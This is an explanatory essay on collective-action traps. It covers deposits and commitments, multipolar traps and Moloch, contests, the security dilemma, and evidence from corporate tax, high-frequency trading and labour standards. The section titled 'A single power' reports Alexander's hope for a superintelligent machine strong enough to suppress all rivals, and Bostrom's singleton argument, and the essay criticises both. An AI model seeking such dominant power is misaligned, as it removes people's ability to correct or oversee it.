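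A matching commitment is a promise to restrain oneself if, or as much as, others do. The economist Joel Guttman analysed such promises in 1978. In the two-herder table, suppose A binds himself to hold back if B does and to add an animal if B does. B then earns 5 by holding back and 4 by adding an animal, so B holds back. With the eight users, a person who withdraws one token from the equilibrium total of 64 loses 0.25 if he acts alone but gains 12 if the other seven have promised to match him. The promise must be binding, because once B has held back, A could earn 6 by breaking it. Someone therefore has to verify B's restraint and then hold A to his promise.

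### Refundable deposits

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to sustain restraint even when users know which season is the last. After each round, every player may pay a sum to a neutral intermediary, who returns the money at the end of the game. The first player to cheat or skip a payment loses his deposits, and everyone reverts to the one-round equilibrium.

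Suppose, for example, that the two herders will share the pasture for exactly three seasons and have a discount factor of 0.9. Each pays in 0.6 after each of the first two seasons and gets 1.2 back at the end. The table gives each herder's total payoff from a given season onwards, discounted to that season.

| Season | Holds back and pays any deposit due | Adds an animal and pays nothing more |
|---|---|---|
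| **1** | 13.38 | 12.84 |
| **2** | 9.98 | 9.60 |
| **3** | 6.20 | 6.00 |

Without the deposit, the last line would be 5 against 6, and cooperation would unravel from there. The herders pay voluntarily because refusing would start the overgrazing at once. Tying up the money costs each of them 0.17 in present value, while overgrazing for all three seasons would cost 2.71.

For any prisoner's dilemma, Salizzoni and colleagues prove that the stake must be at least the temptation to cheat in the last round, which is 1 for the herders. Over a long game, small payments can add up to a large stake while the cost of tying up the money stays limited. Deposits do not help players who would be too impatient to cooperate even if the game never ended.

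Punishing a cheat by reverting to the non-cooperative equilibrium damages the commons. Salizzoni and colleagues show that in a public goods game, some players can keep cooperating after a defection, with deposits that discourage them from defecting too. The deposits then have to be larger, because the cheat still benefits from those players' efforts.

Salizzoni and colleagues only sketch their commons example, without numbers. It uses the fishery of Polasky and colleagues, in which each fish costs more to catch as the stock falls. Every user pays a constant deposit each season while all keep to the plan. If someone cheats, the cheat loses the deposit and everyone goes back to fishing without regard for the future. The deposit might have to be very large, because a cheat does best by taking as many fish as possible in one season, and the prospect of losing the deposit must outweigh that whole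 haul.

The intermediary has to see what every player did, keep the money safe and follow the refund rule it announced, but it doesn't need the power to tax or to compel anyone to join. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme shifts the need for commitment to the intermediary rather than removing it. They also assume that the intermediary observes every action correctly, which would be hard at sea. Others have proposed deposits for climate agreements, where states would have to trust whoever held the money.

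### Is overuse rational?

All these devices are based on the assumption that self-interested users will cheat when they can do so safely. Some philosophers have denied that such cheating is rational.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared a "straightforward maximizer", who always takes the best option available at the moment, with a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with people he expects to cooperate too, even when he could gain by cheating them. If people can read each other's characters, constrained maximizers end up better off because they cooperate with one another and exclude straightforward maximizers. Gauthier therefore concluded that it is rational to be a constrained maximizer and to act like one.

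People's characters do not need to be fully visible for this to work. Suppose a share r of herders are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, while a straightforward maximizer fools one of them with probability q. Compared with the 4 that each earns when both overgraze, a constrained maximizer gains 1 from successful cooperation and loses 1 when someone fools him, so he gains rp − (1 − r)q on average. A straightforward maximizer gains 2 from each victim, or 2rq on average. The constrained maximizer does better if

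p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the herders are of his kind, p must be more than three times q, and if only a tenth are, more than eleven times. Neighbours on a village pasture might manage this, but thousands of boat owners who have never met probably could not.

Critics object that even where the condition holds, a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. A herder may benefit from being someone who keeps his word, but when he decides whether to add the animal, adding it still earns him 6 rather than 5. He would do even better to seem constrained and then cheat. Gauthier's argument gives people a good reason to want a trustworthy character, but it doesn't show that each act of restraint benefits the person who performs it.

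The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that two players who are equally rational, and know it, will reach the same conclusion. They will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. He called this reasoning superrationality. When he tried a version of the prisoner's dilemma on twenty friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15, though everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated.

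The standard reply is that if B reasons as A does, A's choice is evidence about what B will do but has no effect on it. Whatever B has decided, A earns 1 more by adding an animal. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is the same dispute as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to choose the act that causes the best results or the act that is the best evidence of good results. Suppose B will make the same choice as A with probability c. A's expected payoff is 3 + 2c given that he holds back and 6 − 2c given that he adds an animal. Someone who goes by the evidence will therefore hold back if c is above 0.75, but someone who counts only what his act causes will add the animal even if c is 1.

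For most real commons the causal view seems right, and the other view would seldom change the outcome. Fishers differ in their debts, boats and beliefs, so one fisher's restraint is weak evidence that thousands of strangers will hold back too. But restraint can be self-interested even on the causal view if each player's choice responds to how the other decides. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched to a different program would cause the other to defect.

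In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used the term "each-we dilemmas" for cases in which everyone ends up worse off if each person does what is best for himself. Fishers on an overfished sea were one of his examples. Parfit did not think such cases refuted the theory that a rational person pursues his own interest, because the theory is about what each person should do, not what a group should do together. He thought they were a more serious problem for common-sense morality, because morality is supposed to work for people collectively. Under common-sense morality, for instance, parents should put their own children first even when all the children would be better off if no parent did.

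On Parfit's view, people can escape these dilemmas by changing the payoffs, as contracts and deposits do, or by coming to care about something besides their own gain. They may not need to care much, since the eight users keep much more of their rent if each gives even a small weight to the others' gains.

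## What is a multipolar trap?

A multipolar trap is a situation in which competition among several parties presses each to do what harms them all, and none can safely stop alone. The parties may share a resource, as fishers who empty a sea do, but they need not. For example, two countries that arm against each other can both end up poorer and no safer than before. The phrase comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay that the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published in July 2014. The essay draws heavily on *Superintelligence*, a book from the same year in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "multipolar" for a future with many independent powers. He contrasted it with a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, an idea he had already developed in *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004).

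In Alexander's account, people in a competition find they can do better by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, and the others must copy them or drop out. Eventually everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the thing they valued is gone. His fourteen examples include arms races, sweatshops, cancer, and couples who both take jobs to outbid other couples for houses near good schools.

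Alexander named the force behind all this Moloch, after the biblical god of child sacrifice, whom the poet Allen Ginsberg had made a symbol of modern civilization in *Howl*. The name has spread. Language Log's *“Moloch's bargain”?* (2025) describes a linguistics blogger's puzzlement at finding Moloch in a paper on AI, until the blogger saw Alexander cited in the bibliography. Ruby and Ravid, in *Moloch*, an online encyclopedia entry, define the term as a bad Nash equilibrium that nobody can escape by acting alone. This definition summarizes the outcome fairly but leaves out how the parties got there, which the remedy depends on.

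### Hockey helmets

The idea is much older than the name. In 1969, after the ice hockey player Teddy Green suffered a severe head injury from a stick, *Newsweek* asked why players didn't wear helmets. One admitted it was foolish not to, but said he didn't because "the other guys don't". The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory around such choices. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) noted that another player had vowed to start wearing a helmet but was still playing without one. Yet in secret ballots, players almost always favour a rule requiring helmets, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005).

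Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma to many people and asked how many of them would have to hold back before they gained by it. Suppose ten herders can each add an animal that earns its owner 3 but reduces every herder's earnings, including the owner's, by 1. If all ten add one, each ends up 7 worse off. If four hold back, each of them loses 6 instead of 7, because they give up 3 but avoid 4 of damage. The other six do better still and lose only 3. If only three hold back, they do no better than if all ten had added an animal, and one or two would do worse. So a minority may gain by holding back together even when nobody would gain by doing it alone. This isn't always possible. Schelling pointed out that if enough other ships hunt whales without limit, no number of restrained whalers will be better off for their restraint.

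The economist Fred Hirsch applied similar reasoning to status in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He compared people who compete for the best jobs and houses to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. These jobs and houses are positional goods, meaning their value depends on how one person's share compares with other people's. The American economist Robert Frank later argued that much private spending is a positional arms race, and that a tax on high consumption would do the spenders little harm because their relative positions would stay the same.

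### Contests

Overuse of a commons destroys part of what the users share, whereas a contest leaves the prize intact but wastes the effort that rivals put into winning it from one another. Ruby and Ravid give the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications because their competitors do, while the total grant money stays the same.

The economist Gordon Tullock devised the standard model, and Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the research that followed. Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of their total spending, X. A rival who spends x then expects to gain xV/X − x. This is mathematically the same as the fishery in the earlier sections, except that the total catch stays at V however many boats go out.

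As in the fishery, each rival stops when the cost of a unit equals a weighted sum, with a weight of 1/n on what an extra unit adds to the group's return and (n − 1)/n on what the average unit earns. In the contest an extra unit of spending adds nothing to the group's return, the average unit earns V/X, and a unit costs 1. So each rival stops when

(n − 1)/n × V/X = 1

and total spending is

X = (n − 1)V/n

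Each rival spends (n − 1)V/n² and makes an average net gain of V/n². If they had all spent nothing and drawn lots, each would have gained V/n on average. The rivals therefore keep only 1/n of the possible gain, which is worse than in the fishery.

| Number of rivals | Share of possible gain kept in the fishery | Share kept in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 50% |
| 8 | 39.5% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 5% |
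| 100 | 4% | 1% |

Lowering the price of competing doesn't reduce how much rivals spend. If the price of weapons halves, each rival buys twice as many. Rivals spend less when spending has less effect on the result. If a funder gave out half the grant money by lottery, for example, scientists would compete only for the other half and would spend half as much on applications.

The prize also attracts rivals. In Corchón's model, people choose between entering the contest and doing productive work. If the prize is worth 100 and a person could earn 1 elsewhere, ten people enter. They spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each ends up with 1, the same as they would have earned by staying out.

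Some contests don't trap everyone in them. If one of two rivals values the prize at least 2.4 times as much as the other does, he does better by competing for it than by tossing a coin, so he has no reason to agree to a truce on those terms.

### Selection

A third mechanism, selection, doesn't require anyone to make a choice, as the herders and grant applicants do. Alexander imagines rats on a crowded island, some of which give up making art to spend more time looking for food. These rats leave more offspring, so after enough generations there is no art. If they have 10% more surviving offspring per generation than the artists, they go from 1% of the population to 99% in just under 100 generations. No rat needs to understand this for it to happen, and the artists cannot prevent it by agreeing among themselves to keep making art.

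Bostrom applied the argument to the distant future. If people could copy their minds onto computers, those who handed over more and more of their thinking to specialized software might outcompete the rest, until nobody conscious was left to enjoy the wealth. Or conscious workers might survive but have no time for friendship, sport or music. He offered these outcomes as possibilities, not predictions, to show that past progress gives little assurance about where evolution leads, because the activities people value may not always help them multiply.

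Bostrom also distinguished two meanings of "outcompeted". A group may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive at full size while its share of the total shrinks towards nothing. He considered the second a disaster too, because others will have taken resources that the group could have used better. It is surely a smaller disaster, since a village that keeps its festivals while the cities around it grow rich loses much less than a village that starves.

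Selection can also make a contest more wasteful than self-interest would. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100. In equilibrium, each spends 25 and nets 25. If one raises its spending to 26, its expected profit falls to 24.98, but its rival's falls further, to 24.02. A firm that cares only about profit won't do this. But if the less profitable firm goes out of business, the firm that overspends is more likely to survive. This pressure continues until each spends 50 and together they use up the whole prize. The formula shows that with any finite number of rivals, total equilibrium spending is less than the prize. Leininger points out in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that evolutionarily stable behaviour, which no rare alternative can outperform, may leave nothing. People in laboratory contests also often spend more than the equilibrium amount, according to surveys cited in *Evolutionary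 equilibrium in contests*, though a desire to beat the other player is only one of several possible explanations.

### The security dilemma

Countries can fall into such a trap even when none of them wants anything that belongs to its neighbours. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the classic account. It defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the means by which a state tries to become safer make other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on his windows doesn't endanger his neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Germany therefore had reason to fear it, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a fleet of its own, the British saw it as a threat.

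Whether two such countries can stop depends on how each ranks the four possible outcomes. The table gives one country's payoffs in three games, from 4 for its best outcome to 1 for its worst. The other country's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only we arm** | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Neither arms** | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Both arm** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
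| **Only they arm** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the order of the top two payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country arms both out of fear and in the hope of gaining an advantage. In a stag hunt, it arms only out of fear, since it would rather both sides be unarmed than be the only one armed. Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, differs from the prisoner's dilemma in the order of the bottom two payoffs, because a clash would mean war or ruin, which is worse than giving way.

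It can be hard to tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If both Britain and Russia built railways, they would have wasted their money. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum was therefore in favour of building, but it left out the case where neither side built. If Britain would have preferred that outcome to having the only railway, the situation was a stag hunt; otherwise it was a prisoner's dilemma.

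The hockey players had equally mixed reasons for not wearing helmets. Many believed that a helmet would make them play worse. They were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would gain an edge by going without one, whatever the others did. Others feared that opponents would laugh at them for wearing one. That fear would disappear if everyone wore a helmet, so these players were in a stag hunt.

### How much trust is enough?

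In a stag hunt, a country's better choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. Call this confidence p. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better if p is above one-half. In general, the confidence needed is

p > L / (L + G)

Here L is the loss from trusting a country that arms, compared with arming too, and G is the gain from trusting one that holds back, compared with arming alone. Both are 1 in the table. If an unarmed country faced conquest, and the worst payoff were −7 instead of 1, L would be 9 and the country would need to be more than 90% confident that the other would hold back. This is why Jervis regards the fear of being exploited as the strongest driver of the security dilemma. It is also why some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would benefit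 if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since a country that can survive a surprise attack can wait and see.

Trust is harder in larger groups. Suppose eight countries face the payoffs in the table, each decides independently, and all must hold back for any of them to benefit. To be 50% sure that the other seven will all hold back, a country must be about 91% sure of each one.

In a stag hunt, the remedy is to assure each side that the other will cooperate. Punishment is unnecessary because neither side wants to cheat a partner who keeps the agreement. Inspections can provide this assurance. Dividing one large bargain into many small ones can too, because each side risks little at each step and can watch how the other behaves.

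Assurance alone does nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. A herder who is certain that his neighbour will hold back still gains 1 by adding an animal. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine of more than 1 for each extra animal. The prospect of meeting again can also do it. Suppose the two herders share the pasture indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.9, and each chooses between adding an animal every season and following the trigger strategy, which holds back until the other cheats. Their total discounted payoffs are:

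| | B follows the trigger strategy | B always adds an animal |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the trigger strategy** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 39, B gets 42 |
| **A always adds an animal** | A gets 42, B gets 39 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Repetition turns the dilemma into a stag hunt for patient herders: each does best to cooperate if he expects the other to, provided that each can see what the other does. A patient herder risks only 1 by cooperating and stands to gain 8, so he should try it if he thinks there is more than one chance in nine that his neighbour will too.

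In the game of chicken, assurance that a rival will hold back can make matters worse, because a country that is sure of this does best to arm. A country that is sure its rival will arm does best to give way, so each tries to convince the other that it cannot back down. Jervis notes that a country can also gain leverage by threatening to end cooperation that its partners value. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, got his way in the European Common Market by threatening to break it up, because his partners had too much to lose.

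Mistaking one game for another can do harm in either direction. Statesmen who don't see that their own weapons frighten others will treat every response as proof of aggression, and start an arms race that neither side wanted. The British made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. They partly blamed the First World War on such misunderstandings, so they took Hitler for an insecure leader with limited grievances and tried to reassure him, when he wanted conquest.

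### What holds races back

Alexander gave four reasons why competition had not already destroyed everything people value. One is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have plenty to eat until others arrive and breed, and he thought modern economies were in a similar period of temporary plenty. Another is physical limits. A slave owner who starves his workers to save money soon gets less work out of them, so even a ruthless owner stops short of the cruellest treatment.

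Some competitions also reward people for pleasing others. A coffee plantation will lose customers if it lets quality fall too far, and workers if it cuts wages too far. But if it finds a pesticide that raises its yield and slowly poisons coffee drinkers without their knowledge, competition will push every plantation to use it. The harm is then an externality, as is any harm to people who neither buy nor pick the coffee.

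Coordination is the remaining safeguard. Alexander describes it as an agreement plus a way to enforce it, and it doesn't always need a government. For example, students can agree not to cheat and enforce the agreement by shunning classmates who do.

He expected technology to weaken these protections. Machines don't need sleep, and a firm that replaces its workers with robots no longer has to keep workers content. Bostrom had a similar worry about population. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which was possible because humans reproduce slowly and often want few children. Minds that could copy themselves might double in number within days, and then each would soon earn barely enough to exist.

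Alexander may have overestimated how selfish people are. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that he seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are 95% selfish. The models in this and earlier sections suggest that so small a change would help only a little. If eight users of a commons each count the others' gains at 5% of their own, they keep 49% of the rent instead of 39.5%. Eight rivals competing for a prize worth 100 would spend a total of 83 instead of 87.5. Where selection is at work, it may also disfavor kindness, as Hardin argued about conscience. Greater goodwill would help much more, however, and Alexander's argument does not rule it out.

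### A single power

If competition among many powers causes the trap, one solution is a single dominant power. Alexander says the opposite of a trap is a garden, with a gardener who decides what may grow. He ends by hoping for a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all rivals.

Bostrom gives the more careful argument. Suppose selection does favour people who give up everything worthwhile. A country could tax them and subsidize everyone else, but it would then produce less than countries that didn't and eventually fall behind them. Selection would operate between countries instead of within them. Only a power with no outside competitors could keep up such a policy permanently. Bostrom says this could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that enforces itself.

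The argument is strongest for selection and much weaker for the other traps. Two countries in a stag hunt need inspectors rather than a common ruler, and patient herders can restrain each other without a ruler. Bostrom also makes the conclusion conditional on the bleak scenario being the default, and he says nobody knows whether it is. He treats what to do now as a separate question.

The obvious danger is tyranny. Alexander accepts this trade-off, and says that putting one person in charge of everything risks getting a Stalin. His claim that a monarch stands outside all competition, having already won, is doubtful. In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that every ruler depends on supporters such as generals and officials, and must keep paying them off to stay in power. Competing for the loyalty of generals may give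 a ruler worse incentives than competing for votes gives a politician. A secure singleton would raise a different problem. Bostrom requires that no challenge to its constitution can arise from inside, so nobody could correct any mistakes the founders made in it.

Ending competition would also end its benefits. When two shops cut their prices to win customers from each other, both may be caught in a true prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay less. An agreement to stop cutting prices would be a price-fixing cartel. Whether a trap is bad overall therefore depends on how it affects people outside it as well as those inside. Corchón makes a similar distinction between contests. Someone concerned with everyone's welfare would stop firms from fighting over a monopoly, since the fight produces nothing, but might well subsidize a contest to make discoveries.

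The label is so loose that such differences are easy to miss. *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue whose title plays on Alexander's, opens with a man blaming nearly all suffering on an ancient god, until a friend interrupts to guess that he means Moloch. A term used this broadly gives little guidance about any particular case, and Alexander's own examples need quite different remedies. In one, every citizen of an imaginary country gives himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, because the others will kill anyone who stops or who refuses to join in the killing. Those citizens are in a stag hunt, and a believable announcement that everyone will stop on Monday could free them. The same announcement would not save the rats' art, because any rats that ignored it would leave more offspring.

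## Do competitive races happen in practice, and how far do they go?

In a race to the bottom, rivals successively lower a standard, tax or safeguard to gain an advantage. Falling standards alone do not prove that such a race is under way. Twenty governments may cut a tax because each fears losing business to the others, in which case an agreement among them could stop the cuts. But they may also cut it because they have all come to believe that the tax does harm, and then they are not in a multipolar trap.

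### Corporate tax rates

In the early 1980s many rich countries taxed company profits at 40% to 50%. Britain's main rate was 52% in 1982 and is now 25%. *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, covers the much larger group of countries that takes part in its tax talks. That group's average statutory rate, the rate written into law, fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019.

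Early theory predicted something more drastic. As Devereux and Loretz (2012) explain in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, the standard models of 1986 had many small countries and capital that left at the slightest disadvantage, so competition drove the tax to zero. A small example shows why it may stop well before that. Suppose several identical countries each have 100 of taxable profit when their rates are equal. For every percentage point by which one country's rate exceeds the others', it loses 4 of that profit, and for every point below, it gains 4. The rate that raises the most revenue for one country is then

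best rate = 12.5% + half the others' rate

If every country starts at 50%, each collects the most tax by cutting its rate to 37.5%. Once all have done so, the best rate for each falls to about 31%, then 28%, and the cuts shrink until all reach 25%. At that point, cutting one more point would attract 4 in profit and raise 0.96 in tax on it, but lose 1 in tax on the 100 already there. Each country now collects 25 instead of 50. A country that raised its rate alone from 25% to 35% would collect even less, 21, because it would keep only 60 of its 100 in profit.

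How far rates fall depends on how easily profit moves. If each point of difference shifted 10 of profit instead of 4, rates would settle at 10%. A small country has less profit at home to lose by cutting, so it should go lower, as Ireland did with its 12.5% rate. Devereux and Loretz conclude that small countries have led the competition, and that it is strongest in the European Union, where it intensified after low-tax countries joined in 2004.

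### Do countries respond to each other?

Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, looked for such responses in 21 countries between 1982 and 1999. They found that governments responded to one another's rates, but only among countries without capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across borders. This is the best reason to think the responses were competitive, because governments could copy a fashionable policy, or respond to voters who compare them with neighboring governments, even without open borders. Devereux and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall in rates that their model predicts to the lifting of capital controls.

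It is hard to tell from this evidence whether countries are responding to the average of other countries' rates or following a worldwide trend, because in any one year that average is nearly the same whichever country is left out. Devereux and colleagues allowed each country its own trend, which only partly solves this. Overesch and Rincke (2009) instead gave nearby countries more weight, so that Belgium and Portugal, for example, face different averages. This let them remove the effect of anything that affected every country in a given year. Their long-run estimate was very similar. They also found that rates adjust slowly, so one country's cut can go on lowering rates elsewhere for years.

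Evidence from American states suggests that taxes can fall together without a race. When Chirinko and Wilson, in *Tax Competition among U.S. States*, allowed for delayed responses and for differences in how states react to nationwide shocks, the apparent race disappeared. States tended to move their taxes in the opposite direction to their competitors, and the general decline came from shocks that hit all of them. Devereux and Loretz suggest that the federal tax on the same profits may complicate comparisons within a country. The international evidence leans towards competition. Heimberger (2021), in *Corporate tax competition*, pooled 604 estimates from 33 studies and found an effect overall, with no consistent sign that journals had favoured positive results, although the estimates varied with the method.

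### What happened to revenue

Corporate tax revenue did not fall with the rates. On average, it rose from 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, according to *Tax revenue*, Il Sole 24 Ore's report on OECD figures. In low-income countries, it rose from 0.8% of GDP to 3.1%.

One reason revenue rose despite lower rates is that governments also reduced deductions. A 50% tax on a profit of 100 with 40 of deductions raises 30, and so does a 30% tax with no deductions. But for a company that earns 300 with the same 40 of deductions, the change cuts the bill from 130 to 90. Devereux and Loretz note that multinationals may be both more profitable and more mobile than other firms, so governments could use such reforms to compete for them while still taxing everyone else. Another reason is that profits have probably grown. Rising revenue doesn't rule out a race, since governments might have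 collected still more without one, but it does show that the race did not make revenue collapse.

The average corporate tax rate was 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026. It had stopped falling before governments agreed on a minimum tax in October 2021, and the first of them applied that tax only in 2024. The agreement cannot have caused the fall to stop, though it may have helped to keep the rate from falling again.

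### The global minimum tax

The agreement sets a minimum rate of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million. A country can still charge less, but other countries can then collect the difference.

Suppose a German group books €100 million of profit in a tax haven that charges 5%. Under the new rules, Germany can collect the missing €10 million. If Germany doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. But the haven has the first claim if it charges its own top-up tax.

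| | Group pays | Haven collects | Germany collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the minimum tax, haven charges 5%** | €5m | €5m | 0 |
| **With it, haven charges 5%** | €15m | €5m | €10m |
| **With it, haven tops up to 15%** | €15m | €15m | 0 |

The haven used to risk losing the group if it raised its rate. Now the group pays €15 million either way, so the haven gains €10 million by charging the full 15%. A part of profit linked to payroll and physical assets is exempt, so countries can still compete to some extent for real factories and offices.

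Havens have responded as the table suggests they should. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, and that fewer than 10% of multinationals are leaving Guernsey over the tax increase. Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up tax next year (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026).

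The scheme depends on other countries collecting the tax that a haven does not, but they have agreed not to collect it from American groups. A package announced in January 2026 exempts groups with a US parent from both rules that let other countries collect this tax, on the grounds that US law already taxes their profits sufficiently. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) traces the exemption to a June 2025 deal among the G7 countries. The exemption applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, and the United States was initially the only country to qualify, according to MHA's *Pillar Two*.

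An American company in Ireland still pays Ireland's top-up tax. If a haven has no such tax, only the United States can now tax the company's profit there further. That haven can again attract American companies by undercutting other countries' taxes, to the extent that US tax leaves the companies a saving. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider this arrangement better than abandoning the global minimum tax altogether. That seems right as long as most havens keep their top-up taxes, and they have a financial reason to keep them while enough other countries enforce the rules. The participating countries plan to review the effects on competition by 2029.

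The first year's results are mixed. The OECD paper *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, to separate the tax's effect from most of what affected all multinationals that year. Companies subject to the tax paid higher effective rates, with limited evidence of any effect on investment or jobs, according to a news report carried by the American radio station WDEZ. The OECD put the extra revenue at €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* notes that an earlier forecast was 6.5% to 8.1%, and that only about 55 of the original 140 jurisdictions have started to implement the tax. The shortfall came before the American exemption took effect.

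Countries can also compete through subsidies. Suppose a company earns 100, pays 15 in tax and receives a credit of 10 that the government would pay in cash if the company owed nothing. The minimum-tax rules count such a credit as extra income instead of lower tax, so the company's rate is 15/110, or 13.6%. The top-up to 15% takes only 1.5. The company keeps the other 8.5 of the credit, and the country has in effect undercut the minimum.

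### High-frequency trading

Stock traders who compete on speed are racing for a fixed prize. For example, a fund that tracks the largest American companies trades in New York, while futures on the same companies trade in Chicago. When the Chicago price jumps, someone in New York is briefly still offering the fund at the old price. The first trader to accept that offer makes an almost riskless profit at the expense of whoever posted it, who is rushing to cancel. Exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive, so the first order wins even if it is only a millionth of a second ahead.

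In 2010 a company called Spread Networks opened a straighter cable between New York and Chicago, at a cost of about $300 million. It cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon beat it. Investors gain almost nothing from prices that adjust three milliseconds sooner. According to the slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, the competition also doesn't use up the opportunities to profit from speed, which appear to stay constant.

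Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on continuous trading. They propose batch auctions, in which the exchange gathers orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then settles them all at one price. A trader who is 5 millionths of a second faster than a rival then benefits only if news arrives in the last 5 millionths of a second of the interval, or about one time in 20,000. Traders who want the same outdated offer also have to outbid each other. If a share on offer at 100.00 is suddenly worth 100.05, the fastest buyer in a continuous market keeps the 0.05 difference, whereas buyers in an auction bid the price up to almost 100.05.

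These races are hard to measure because ordinary trading records show only the winner. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Their data covered 43 days in 2015 and 2.2 billion messages, according to the NBER's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The failed messages show directly who lost, whereas studies of tax have to infer rivalry from correlations. The traders may all be reacting to the same news, but they are still rivals because only one of them can get the trade.

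Each of the hundred largest British shares had about one race a minute. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act as a tax on trading of about 0.005%, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. They also estimate that ending the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade at short notice, by 17%. Across the world's stock markets, they estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake.

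That last figure extrapolates from a few weeks in London, and it measures the prize, not what firms spend on speed. But the prize limits the waste, since firms that spent more than they could win would eventually give up. Physics is a weaker limit because a firm needs only to be faster than its rivals. No signal can travel from Chicago to New York and back in less than about 7.6 thousandths of a second, so the competition moves to ever smaller delays inside the exchange. Most large exchanges still run continuous trading. They also sell fast connections to traders, so they have little reason to make speed worthless.

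### Labour standards

Governments may also compete by letting employers treat workers worse. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that standards in one country tended to fall when they fell elsewhere. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the law itself, which is plausible because a government can send out fewer inspectors without holding a vote.

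However, a race to the top would also produce a positive correlation, because each country's standards would rise as the others' rose. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, therefore looked only at cases where the standards of a country's competitors had got worse. They counted two countries as close competitors if they exported similar products, and gave more weight to competitors that exported a lot, because what happens in China should matter more to Cambodia than the reverse.

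To rule out influence running the other way, they used only the part of competitors' standards that they could predict from those countries' level of democracy and the ideology of their governments. They found no race in either of two data sets, which covered 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. One estimate was slightly above zero and the other slightly below, and neither was statistically significant. They also did not find that competition had kept countries from improving their standards. Their method would mislead if democracy spread directly from one exporter to another, but that would tend to make standards move together, so the error would more likely create a false race than hide a real one.

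The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Davies and Vadlamannati focused on competition for foreign investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested competition for export markets and say that their result may not apply to investment. Workers' rights deteriorated in many countries over the period, but export competition doesn't seem to be the reason.

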